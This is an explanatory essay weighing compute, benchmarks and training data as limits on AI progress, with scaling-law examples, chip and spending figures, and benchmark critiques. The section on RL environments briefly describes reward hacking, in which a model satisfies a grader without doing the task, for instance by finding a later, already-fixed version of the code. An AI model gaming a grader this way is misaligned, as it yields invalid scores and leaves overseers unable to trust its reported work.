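# Is AI progress limited by compute, or by benchmarks and data? The arguments and who holds them

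## What it means for something to limit AI progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have become far more capable since the early 2010s, and the people who build and study them disagree about what stops them from improving faster. Some say the limit is compute, the computing power that developers use to train models, run experiments and serve users. Others think that benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems, are weak and steer research in poor directions. Others say that the scarce input is suitable training data. These claims can all be true, because a shortage that stops a doctoral student may not affect a company that owns a data centre.

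Most of the debate concerns language models, which are programs that learn from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Developers then train them further to answer questions, write software or carry out longer tasks. Improving a model takes compute, data, better algorithms (the design of the model and the procedure for training it) and researchers, who invent the algorithms and choose the data.

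These inputs depend on one another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which models how AI might speed up its own development, divides compute into three uses: training a model, running experiments, and running existing models to help with the research. It cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Much of what looks like progress in algorithms therefore depends on compute. The paper defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute that a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. On one simple version of that measure, the training needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Cleaner or better-chosen data can also reduce the training needed, so whether a gain counts as "algorithms"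 or "data" depends partly on how it is classified.

Benchmarks sit oddly in this list. They affect progress mostly at one remove, through what researchers decide to work on.

### The two jobs of a benchmark

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) say a benchmark has four components: a problem that specifies what a model must predict, a dataset with separate parts for training and evaluation, a scoring rule, and a public leaderboard. Their example is MNIST, which contains small images of handwritten digits. A model must identify each digit, and its score is the share it gets right. Current methods reach about 99.87%, which leaves little room to tell good systems from better ones. Researchers call this saturation.

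The benchmark format began as a way for a funding agency to measure progress. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose work the US defence research agency DARPA supported, gave a group of students one summer to build "a significant portion of a visual system". Promises of that kind kept failing, and DARPA had no good way to tell whether the research it funded was making progress. In the late 1980s it adopted what people now call the Common Task Framework, in which every team gets the same public training data and a neutral referee scores the results on data that the teams have not seen.

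Benchmarks also gave researchers a shared score to aim at. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers in speech recognition and machine translation, who had been getting new results twice a year, could now test an idea every hour. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs from 2009, gave computer vision a shared target too. Its creator, Fei-Fei Li, called large-scale object recognition the field's "north star".

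A benchmark can set a useful target for research even when its scores don't predict how accurate a system will be elsewhere. Moritz Hardt, in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, points out that accuracy scores from the ImageNet period do not carry over even to similar datasets, but the ranking of models does. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web images, matching ImageNet only in size, and trained the main model designs on it from scratch. The models ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet, which was therefore a good guide to which methods deserved more work.

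Conversely, a test can measure something accurately and still steer the field badly. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a 2025 review, draws on Koch and Peterson's argument that when only record accuracy earns a high-status publication, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". *Reality Check* (2025) adds that benchmarks shape investment as well as research priorities.

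The claim that benchmarks limit progress can mean that they measure it badly or that they give researchers the wrong target. Bad measurement hides or exaggerates progress but doesn't necessarily slow it. A bad target does slow progress, because people spend years on the wrong problem. Both faults often come from poor construct validity, which means that the test does not measure the ability its makers or users say it measures.

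### Where a benchmark is also training data

Reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which have spread since about 2024, belong to the debates about both benchmarks and data. In RL, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. An RL environment is the simulated setting in which this happens. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI, describe it as the actions the model can take and the surroundings that determine what those actions do. Each task consists of an instruction and a grader.

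One of their examples is a software project with a bug. The environment supplies the files, the operating system and the tools. The task is to repair the code, and the grader runs the project's tests. A developer can use this package for reinforcement learning, or as a benchmark by recording how often a finished model succeeds. The developer can also collect the successful attempts and train another model to imitate them. An employee of one supplier told Barber and Denain that customers request these packages for training perhaps ten to twenty times as often as for benchmarking.

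Benchmarks and training tasks also share quality problems. Models sometimes satisfy the grader without doing the task, which engineers call reward hacking. For instance, a model might look up a later version of the project in which someone has already fixed the bug. Reward hacking makes a benchmark score invalid, and in training it reinforces cheating. If every attempt at a task succeeds, or every attempt fails, the task cannot separate good models from bad ones, and the training algorithm has no difference between attempts to learn from.

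People who say the field lacks a good test of office work may therefore want the same thing built as people who say developers lack good training tasks for it. But the same tasks cannot be used to both train and test one model. Freiesleben and Zezulka set several conditions for reading a score as an estimate of performance on new cases, and one is that the evaluation data be independent of the model. Once a developer trains on a task, a high score on it is much weaker evidence of how the model will perform on new ones.

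### The binding constraint

Every input limits AI progress in the trivial sense that progress would stop without it. Economists who study poor countries face a similar difficulty, because almost any poor country has many problems. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) advises governments to look for the most binding constraint rather than work through the whole list. This is the constraint whose slight easing would have the largest direct effect, and it may not be the one that looks worst. For example, a country that taxes foreign borrowing heavily may gain almost nothing from abolishing the tax if it has nothing worth investing in.

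By analogy, the binding constraint on AI progress is the input whose increase would raise progress most, with the other inputs held as they are. Economists usually express such an effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows from one per cent more of an input. For an output Y and an input X it is

ε = ∂ log Y / ∂ log X

and the binding constraint is the input with the highest value. Cunningham and colleagues build their model of AI progress out of quantities of this kind.

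Under this definition, whether an input limits progress depends on how much adding more of it would help now. Compute could have produced most of the gains of the past decade, with data mattering little until last year, and data could still be the binding constraint today. How strongly progress responds to each input changes as the inputs grow, particularly when they are complements, so that more of one helps little without more of the other.

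The definition also leaves out prices. Barber and Denain put OpenAI's projected spending on research compute in 2026 at around $19 billion. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on RL environments. On those figures, one per cent more compute costs about $190 million and one per cent more environments about $10 million, so environments could be the better purchase even with a much smaller elasticity. A company that could buy any amount of every input would adjust its spending until an extra dollar brought the same benefit wherever it was spent, and its only constraint would then be its budget. It makes most sense to call an input a bottleneck when money can't readily buy more of it, such as when chips have sold out, usable text has run short, or nobody knows how to grade the task.

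### A worked example

A formula from 2022 shows how the binding constraint can move from one input to another. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted an equation to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never wholly predictable. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. A, B, a and b are constants that come from the fit.

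A second formula, C ≈ 6ND, gives training compute, where C is the number of arithmetic operations. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations, for a total of six. Compute has no separate term in the loss formula, and developers use it to train a larger model, to train on more text, or both.

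Suppose a developer has 1 trillion tokens and cannot get more. Any extra compute must then go into a larger model. With the constants E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658, the formula gives the following.

| Parameters (N) | Compute (6ND) | Loss (L) | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6 × 10^21 | 2.26 | |
| 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | 2.06 | 0.20 |
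| 100 billion | 6 × 10^23 | 1.97 | 0.09 |
| 1 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | 1.93 | 0.04 |
| unlimited | unlimited | 1.90 | 0.03 |

Each row down to 1 trillion parameters uses ten times as much compute as the row above it, but the loss falls by less than half as much as it did in the previous step. No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.90, because the penalty for limited text doesn't change. If the developer finds ten times as much text, the model with 1 trillion parameters reaches 1.89, which is lower than a model of any size can reach with the original text.

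The formula also gives the model size at which the constraint shifts from compute to data. Adding 1% more parameters takes as much compute as adding 1% more text, because compute depends on the product of the two. At 1 billion parameters, the extra parameters lower the loss four times as much as the extra text. At 1 trillion, the extra text lowers it almost three times as much as the extra parameters. The two effects are equal at about 54 billion parameters, or about 19 tokens per parameter. People who say compute is the limit and people who say data is the limit could both accept this formula and disagree only about how much more text developers can obtain.

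Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result by training a new model, Chinchilla, and comparing it with Gopher, an earlier model from their company, DeepMind. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was trained with the same compute, but it was a quarter of the size and used 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. Gopher was limited by its developers' knowledge of algorithms rather than by a lack of chips or text, because they did not yet know how best to divide their compute between model size and training data.

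The constants in the example differ from those Hoffmann and colleagues published. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from the colours of a chart in the original paper, fitted the equation again and got different values. The original fitting software had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of summing them, and rounding in the text made the published constants less accurate still. The corrected constants lower the best ratio from about 70 tokens per parameter to about 20, in line with the two other methods in the 2022 paper and the ratio used to train Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) traces the near-constant ratio to a and b being almost equal.

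In the example, the correction raises the floor from 1.85 to 1.90, a bigger change than the last tenfold increase in compute produces. These numbers are only illustrative. Hoffmann and colleagues' largest models had about 16 billion parameters, so the lower rows of the table extrapolate a long way. The models were also trained on less than one full pass over the data, so the fit does not cover repeated training on the same text. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula that predicts the loss more accurately in most of its comparisons. Loss on ordinary text is also only a loose measure of whether a model can repair software or prove a theorem.

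### Whose progress

Hausmann and colleagues started from the observation that binding constraints differ between settings. In AI, the settings range from a single academic project to the world's most capable systems, and people often quote evidence from one as if it applied to another.

Whether compute limits a university research group depends on what the group is studying. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting more. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) found that an academic group could use four GPUs to reproduce Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, in 18 days. Its developers had used 64 GPUs for three days. At that rate, a group can do about twenty such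 runs a year, which allows it to study models of that size but not how a model with a trillion parameters behaves in training. The number of GPUs may hardly matter to a researcher who designs a test of grammar.

The best figures for a whole research field come from natural language processing, the study of how computers can handle human language. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) recorded the GPUs reported in 13,921 papers from the field's three leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most computing hardware accounted for 84% to 90% of the reported computing capability but only 27% to 32% of the citations. With year, venue and topic held constant, ten times the hardware was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking.

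That is a weak link, and there are reasons not to rely on it. Only 38.5% of the papers gave both the type and the number of their GPUs, and the figures don't include how long the GPUs ran. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), which looked at work on large general-purpose models, found that institutions with more computing power did tend to produce more cited papers. Citation rankings also only compare papers with one another, so they can miss progress across the whole field. If every NLP group received ten times the hardware, the field might advance a great deal while the rankings stayed the same.

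A single company faces different limits from the world as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues note that one AI firm can buy more chips or data as it grows without much effect on their price. The world as a whole cannot do this, at least until somebody builds more factories and power stations. When a company outbids a competitor for chips, it gets chips the competitor would have had, and the total supply stays the same.

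The most capable systems depend on that total and on how well the leading companies use it. Allen and Taufer report that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, that Epoch AI traced none to a university, and that the training compute of notable models has been doubling roughly every five months. In September 2026 the US National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a national AI computing resource for researchers. That money could transform what many university groups attempt, but it is less than 0.2% of OpenAI's $19 billion and is unlikely to advance the frontier directly.

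### The communities in the debate

The people who argue about these limits belong to several communities. NLP researchers publish at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which published the papers that Chen and colleagues counted. Other machine-learning academics work on subjects such as computer vision, robotics and learning theory, mostly at universities and with university equipment. Staff at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, have direct knowledge of the largest training runs but publish only part of what they learn.

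AI forecasters and safety researchers try to estimate when systems will reach given abilities and what dangers will follow, and many base these estimates on compute. *GATE* (2025), an economic model by Epoch AI, treats progress as the accumulation of "effective compute", which is compute adjusted for better algorithms. Epoch AI says the model leaves out the availability and quality of data. Policy analysts at think tanks, universities and public bodies advise governments on issues such as chip exports, research funding and regulation.

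These groups overlap. For example, Raji and colleagues' critique of benchmarks had five authors, two from a university linguistics department and the others from Google Research and the Mozilla Foundation.

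## The case that compute is the main limit

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, gave this view its best-known statement in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods which make use of computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin".

Sutton's reasoning starts with the price of computing, which has fallen exponentially for decades. A research project lasts a few years, and researchers tend to work as if their computing power will stay the same. Under that assumption, the obvious way to improve results is to build in human knowledge of the subject, such as chess strategy or the sounds of speech. The gains from this eventually run out, while simpler methods keep improving because computing keeps getting cheaper. Sutton names two kinds of method that can use almost any amount of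 computing: search, which tries many possibilities, and learning, which adjusts a system from data or experience.

Most computer-chess researchers wanted programs that captured how people understand the game, and many of them dismissed the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 as brute force because it relied on massive, deep search. About 20 years later, Go programs that combined large-scale search with self-play (learning by playing against themselves) overtook those that relied on human knowledge of the game. In a speech-recognition competition that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, statistical methods that did much more computation beat entrants that built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Early computer vision programs looked for edges and simple solid shapes, but modern neural networks have dropped nearly all of that and perform much better.

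Sutton chose these cases to make his point, and they involve more than faster machines. The Go programs needed self-play, and modern speech recognition needed what he calls "huge training sets". So the cases support the view that compute drives progress when combined with methods and data that can use it.

Sutton also writes that massively more computation "inevitably becomes available", so the essay doesn't claim that compute is scarce. He criticizes the direction of research, specifically researchers who spend their careers on methods that can't benefit from more computation. Drawing a claim about limits from the Lesson requires another step. If chess and speech recognition had to wait for faster machines, then faster machines would have brought success sooner, and compute was the binding constraint at the time. That is plausible for chess in 1997, but less clear for the other cases, where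 researchers might have tried the winning methods earlier on the machines they had.

### The measurements of 2018 and 2020

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated the compute used to train the models behind a set of well-known results. It either counted the arithmetic operations from the model's design, or multiplied the number of chips by the training time and assumed that the chips ran at about a third of their top speed. The two methods agreed closely for AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the boom in deep learning. From AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by self-play, the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. If it had doubled every two years, as in Moore's law, the historical pace of improvement in chips, it would have grown sevenfold.

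OpenAI attributed most of this growth to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. In Sutton's account, by contrast, compute grows because machines get cheaper. If growth comes from spending, companies compete for compute, and it can run short.

OpenAI's 2018 analysis named algorithms, data and compute as three drivers of progress, and focused on compute because it was the easiest to count. The analysis covered results that used a lot of compute for their time, and an appendix listed important recent results that had needed little. It could not show how much of the improvement came from compute.

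In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a language model's loss falls along a power law as compute grows, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same proportion of the loss. Developers could use these scaling laws to estimate what a larger training run would achieve before paying for it. In *AI and Compute* (2022), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser used OpenAI's equations to calculate that training a model with 100 trillion parameters would take at least 83,000 GPUs running for a year and cost over $2 billion.

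Hoffmann and colleagues later corrected the advice on how to divide compute between parameters and training text, so nobody would now design such a model that way, but the general finding held up.

### Compute in 2026

Epoch AI writes in its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, that "the story is dominated by scale". Scale here means more compute, power and data together, so this isn't a claim about compute alone. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total among the top five models. That yearly rate is about half what OpenAI measured in 2018. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year.

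The supply of AI chips has grown more slowly than training compute. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations of chips. Training compute cannot grow fivefold a year for long when the output of new chips grows only 2.5-fold, unless developers train for longer or use a larger share of the world's chips.

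The leading labs have been taking a larger share of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers were using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranges are wide, and DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. OpenAI's computing power had grown about 17-fold in two years.

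These estimates add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's working total at around 16 million if chips take three months to install, which would give the five labs 38%. If installation takes six months, the total falls to 12 million and their share rises to about half. The rest runs smaller developers' models, systems that recommend videos and adverts, and AI for other fields such as biology.

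The leading labs' compute can therefore still grow faster than the world's supply, but only for a few years. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute, quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, and reach about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry can build more.

Compute takes longer to build as investment grows. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI estimated the lead time from planning to use at different levels of investment by one lab.

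| Main constraint | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

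Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to a project's lead time. Investors also wait longer to see whether the last round of spending paid off, which should make them slower to approve the next. The essay predicted that this would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster of chips from about 2030 to about 2035.

The predicted slowdown had not reached the two biggest spenders by late 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Epoch AI also found that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Lead times vary. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was more typical. Still, the table supports the compute view, because a lab with unlimited money could rent a few thousand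 more GPUs this week but could not get a new chip factory before about 2030.

### Training, experiments and serving users

A shortage of compute slows progress differently in each of these uses. When a developer lacks compute for a final training run, it has to train a smaller model, train it on less text, or wait. A lab can protect its most important run by taking chips from other work. Epoch AI estimates that a lab with the equivalent of a million H100s could carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once. As of 2025, Epoch AI thought that labs could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two after growth in their total compute slowed, by giving training a bigger share.

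If a lab gives its next model more chips by taking them from experiments, later models suffer. Its researchers test fewer ideas, or test them on models too small to show whether the ideas would work in the largest ones. This kind of shortage is hard to observe from outside, because nobody sees the improvements a lab failed to discover. People who consider compute the main limit think a lab that seems short of ideas may instead be short of chips to test them on.

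Every use of a model takes compute, and companies serve users with the same chips that their researchers need. When capacity runs short, a company can make customers wait, raise its prices or turn people away. The current model is no worse, but the company earns less money to pay for the next one. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve users and half for research and development, which had a larger share in 2024.

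More compute at the time of use can also make an existing model more capable, by letting it reason for longer or produce many answers and choose the best. *GATE*, Epoch AI's economic model of automation, represents this as

C = C_T × ι^(1/m)

where C_T is the compute used in training, ι is the factor by which the user increases the compute spent on a task, and C is the training compute that would have given the same ability without the extra effort. The constant m is between about 1 and 2. If m is 2, spending 100 times as much on a task is worth as much as training with 10 times the compute. The exchange works only within limits, usually no more than a few factors of ten. Some tasks are too hard for a given model however long it runs, and then only more training will help.

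In 2026 the compute shortage was easiest to see in serving users. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the number of tokens the world could serve was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand seemed to be growing about tenfold. In November Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had risen 4.6-fold in a year, faster than the earlier estimate of supply growth but still well short of tenfold. Epoch AI also reported that the price of renting a GPU for an hour rose by about 30% during 2026, even though the hardware was improving. GPU time normally gets cheaper, so the increase is good evidence of scarcity.

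### What the labs said and spent

In accounts published in October 2026 in preparation for selling shares to the public, Anthropic said that developing and deploying its models "depends on our access to enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Companies have legal reasons to list every risk in such a document, so the statement alone doesn't prove much. The details are more informative. Compute was Anthropic's largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Its main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell rival AI products, and Anthropic warned investors that they might keep scarce capacity for themselves.

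Anthropic's updated filing in November showed the cost of the compute shortage. Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026) reports that the company spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, and that compute and infrastructure rose from 48% to 58% of revenue. Short-term contracts therefore made up about half of the compute bill. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. The company blamed the short-term contracts for most of the swing from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million.

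The loss exaggerates the problem because it includes a $2 billion noncash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit. More important for the compute view, the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. It could afford more compute, but cheaper capacity wasn't ready, so it paid a premium. This fits the description of a bottleneck as an input that money can't readily buy more of.

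The shortage is weaker evidence about the limits on research, because much of Anthropic's demand for chips came from customers, whose use of its models was growing very fast. A company that urgently needs chips to serve paying users might gain less from giving the same chips to its researchers. The shortage could still slow research, since customers and researchers draw on the same supply, but it is not clear from the accounts by how much.

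Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company must pay even if its customers leave. Executives who thought chips would soon be plentiful would have little reason to take that risk. OpenAI seems to have made a similar judgement. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. If Barber and Denain's figure of $19 billion for OpenAI's research compute is right, well under half of this is for research. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) concluded that even the industry's record capital spending of nearly $700 billion a year was not buying enough compute to meet demand.

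Some of the same evidence suggests that even if compute limits the frontier as a whole, it may not be a good explanation of which company is ahead. Google DeepMind probably had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, yet in May 2026 Epoch AI thought DeepMind was behind Anthropic and OpenAI at coding with agents. Epoch AI had listed SpaceXAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but SpaceXAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second one for up to $15 billion a year. So some of SpaceXAI's compute was worth more to a competitor than to SpaceXAI itself.

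### Forecasts built on compute

Many forecasters treat compute as the main variable when they estimate how soon AI will be able to do most human work. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued as early as the 1970s that machine intelligence would have to wait for enough computing power. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" turned this idea into a detailed forecast. Cotra used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much compute it would take to train a model that could transform the economy. She then projected when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it, allowing for cheaper chips and better algorithms. Tom Davidson's 2023 model replaced the single threshold with gradual automation, in which AI takes over a growing share of tasks, including those in AI research.

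*GATE* continues this line of work, and it quotes Sutton in support of its starting point. Its central quantity is effective compute. If H is the number of operations per year that a dollar of hardware provides, and S is the number of "effective" operations that each real operation is worth, then a unit of effective compute costs

1 / (H × S)

Better hardware raises H, but only for new chips. Better software raises S for every chip already in use. In the model, software improves according to

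(growth rate of S) = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

where I is spending on software research and θ, φ and λ are constants. If φ is above zero, improvements get harder to find as software gets better, and spending has to rise to keep up the pace. The model then converts effective compute into the share of human tasks that AI can perform. Automation makes the economy grow, and the economy puts part of the proceeds into more compute.

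The studies that *GATE* relies on found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months. Training compute also grows fivefold a year, so effective compute grows roughly 8- to 13-fold a year. Forecasters can draw on past measurements of both trends, but nobody has a comparable series for the quality of research ideas or the usefulness of data. *GATE* argues that few other factors predict progress as well as compute adjusted for software.

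The adjustment makes the claim weaker than it sounds. A better training method or a cleaner dataset raises effective compute without any new chips, so a person could accept every equation in the model and still think that algorithms matter more than hardware. The forecasts support the weaker claim that AI progress has followed the combined growth of compute and software. They do not show that hardware is the binding constraint, because they start from the assumption that compute is the right thing to track.

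These models can also give strange results when they leave out the practical difficulties of building. *GATE* implies that the best course would be to invest $25 trillion in AI today, a prediction Epoch AI itself calls dubious. Real investors don't know what returns to expect, and they prefer to scale up in stages.

### Whether the growth can continue

In 2022 Lohn and Musser argued that compute had driven progress for a decade but would soon stop doing so because nobody could pay for it. They started from OpenAI's estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months. At that rate, and at Google's advertised prices, the largest run would cost over $450 million by the end of 2021 and more than annual US GDP by June 2026. Even if the compute that a dollar could buy doubled every two years, the cost would pass US GDP by May 2027. They also expected a shortage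 of chips, since by the end of 2025 one model would need every GPU in every data centre for three years.

Lohn and Musser also saw an engineering problem. The largest models no longer fitted on one processor, so developers had to split them across hundreds and pass results back and forth, which caused delays that got worse as models grew. Lohn and Musser expected progress to depend more on better algorithms and on applications suited to particular problems, and they advised governments to put talent ahead of computing power.

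They were right that the old trend would break. Compute for the largest models grew roughly tenfold a year between 2012 and 2018 and has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. But even at the slower rate, training compute grew about 10,000-fold, and investors paid for far more of it than seemed likely in 2022. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. That is almost 1% of world output.

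The same difficulty now arises on a much larger scale. Once the leading labs have taken most of the world's AI compute, quadrupling it every year would require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending annually, even with better chips. With spending starting at about $1 trillion in 2027, that would be possible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth. Epoch AI concludes that the growth of compute "is not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon". On its dashboard, however, it describes current trends as apparently set to continue through 2030. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes an August 2026 case study which found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. It also includes June figures showing that capital spending by five large technology companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow within months.

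If the money does run out, and AI progress slows along with growth in compute, compute would look even more like the main limit. The compute view would be weakened if growth in compute slowed but progress continued as before, because researchers had found another way to improve their systems. Lohn and Musser doubted that this would be easy. Between 2012 and 2018, better algorithms cut the compute needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 25, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold.

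Another CSET report makes a more optimistic case for the alternatives. It estimates that raising the training budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of programming problems a model solved from about 65% to about 75%. On the same curve, a billion-dollar model would reach only about 80%, and a trillion-dollar model 90%. People had already beaten those scores by finding better ways to use existing models. Some of these methods, such as generating many programs and keeping one that passes a test, also need extra compute, but far less than a trillion dollars' worth.

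## The case that weak benchmarks and unclear direction are the main limit

The CSET curve measures progress by the share of programming problems a model solves, which makes sense only if those problems resemble the programming people want done. Critics of benchmarks start from doubts about this kind of resemblance. Researchers keep the changes that raise a score and drop the ones that don't, so their many small decisions add up to a better system only if the score tracks the ability they want. Otherwise they produce a system that is good at the test, and extra compute only raises its test score faster.

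Critics have plenty of evidence that benchmark scores don't always reflect models' abilities. To show that weak benchmarks limit progress, they also need to show that researchers would have got further with better ones, which is much harder. Even so, 88% of NLP respondents in a 2022 survey thought the field focused too much on optimizing benchmark performance.

### What a sound benchmark would need

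Bowman and Dahl (2021) wrote in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that evaluation was broken for many language tasks. GLUE, a collection of nine such tasks with a public leaderboard, opened in 2018, and within three years models had approached or passed human scores on all nine. In 2019 the organizers of its successor, SuperGLUE, asked NLP researchers to submit harder tasks. They left out most of the submissions because BERT, a language model Google had released the year before, already did as well on them as a majority vote of crowdworkers. By 2021 models had effectively saturated the eight tasks they kept. Yet systems at the top of these leaderboards could fail simple tests of the skills the tasks were meant to measure.

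Bowman and Dahl proposed four criteria for a sound benchmark. A model should reach near-human scores only if it can do the task, so the questions need to cover the full range of language involved. The labels should be correct. The test should be large enough, or hard enough, to detect any important difference between models. And it should not favour models with harmful social biases, which can happen when its text contains stereotypes and a model scores better by assuming them.

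Correct labels are hard to get because people disagree about some of the answers. Most American English speakers would probably say that "Ed ate a burrito" does not imply "Ed ate a sandwich", but some pedants and regulators have said it does. Bowman and Dahl cite a study that found about 20% of examples to be significantly ambiguous in several datasets that test this kind of inference. A model trained on thousands of these judgements can learn which answer most people give, while a person taking the test can only give their own. The model may therefore get a "superhuman" score without understanding the sentences any better than people do.

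As models improve, a test that had enough questions for one generation can have too few for the next. A test with a few thousand questions can detect a rise from 80% to 81%, which removes one error in twenty. A rise from 98% to 98.1% also removes one error in twenty, but Bowman and Dahl say that detecting it takes about a hundred times as many questions. The textbook formula for sampling error gives a figure closer to twelve times, because scores near 100% vary less by chance.

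Bowman and Dahl thought that a popular remedy at the time, collecting only questions that some current model got wrong, made benchmarks worse. A new model could top such a leaderboard by making different mistakes from the old model, even if it made just as many. The filtering also removed every part of the task that the old model already did well.

Bowman and Dahl also described how a bad metric slows a field down. People with better systems can't show that they are better, newcomers don't know where to start, and specialists can choose whichever evaluation makes their work look best. This account is plausible, but Bowman and Dahl did not try to measure the slowdown.

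While others believed that researchers could repair benchmarks, Raji and colleagues thought that some were beyond repair. They argued that no dataset can stand for general ability in language or vision, because a dataset is finite and particular people assemble it at a particular time for a particular purpose. They compared trying to build such a dataset to a children's story in which a museum claims to hold everything in the whole wide world, a claim that adding more rooms would not make true.

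GLUE's creators, for example, informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and dropped those with awkward licences, complicated formats or too little room for improvement. They did not base the choice on a theory of what language understanding consists of. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a dictionary-like database that linguists had built for other purposes. About 45% of ImageNet's images came from the United States and about 1% from China.

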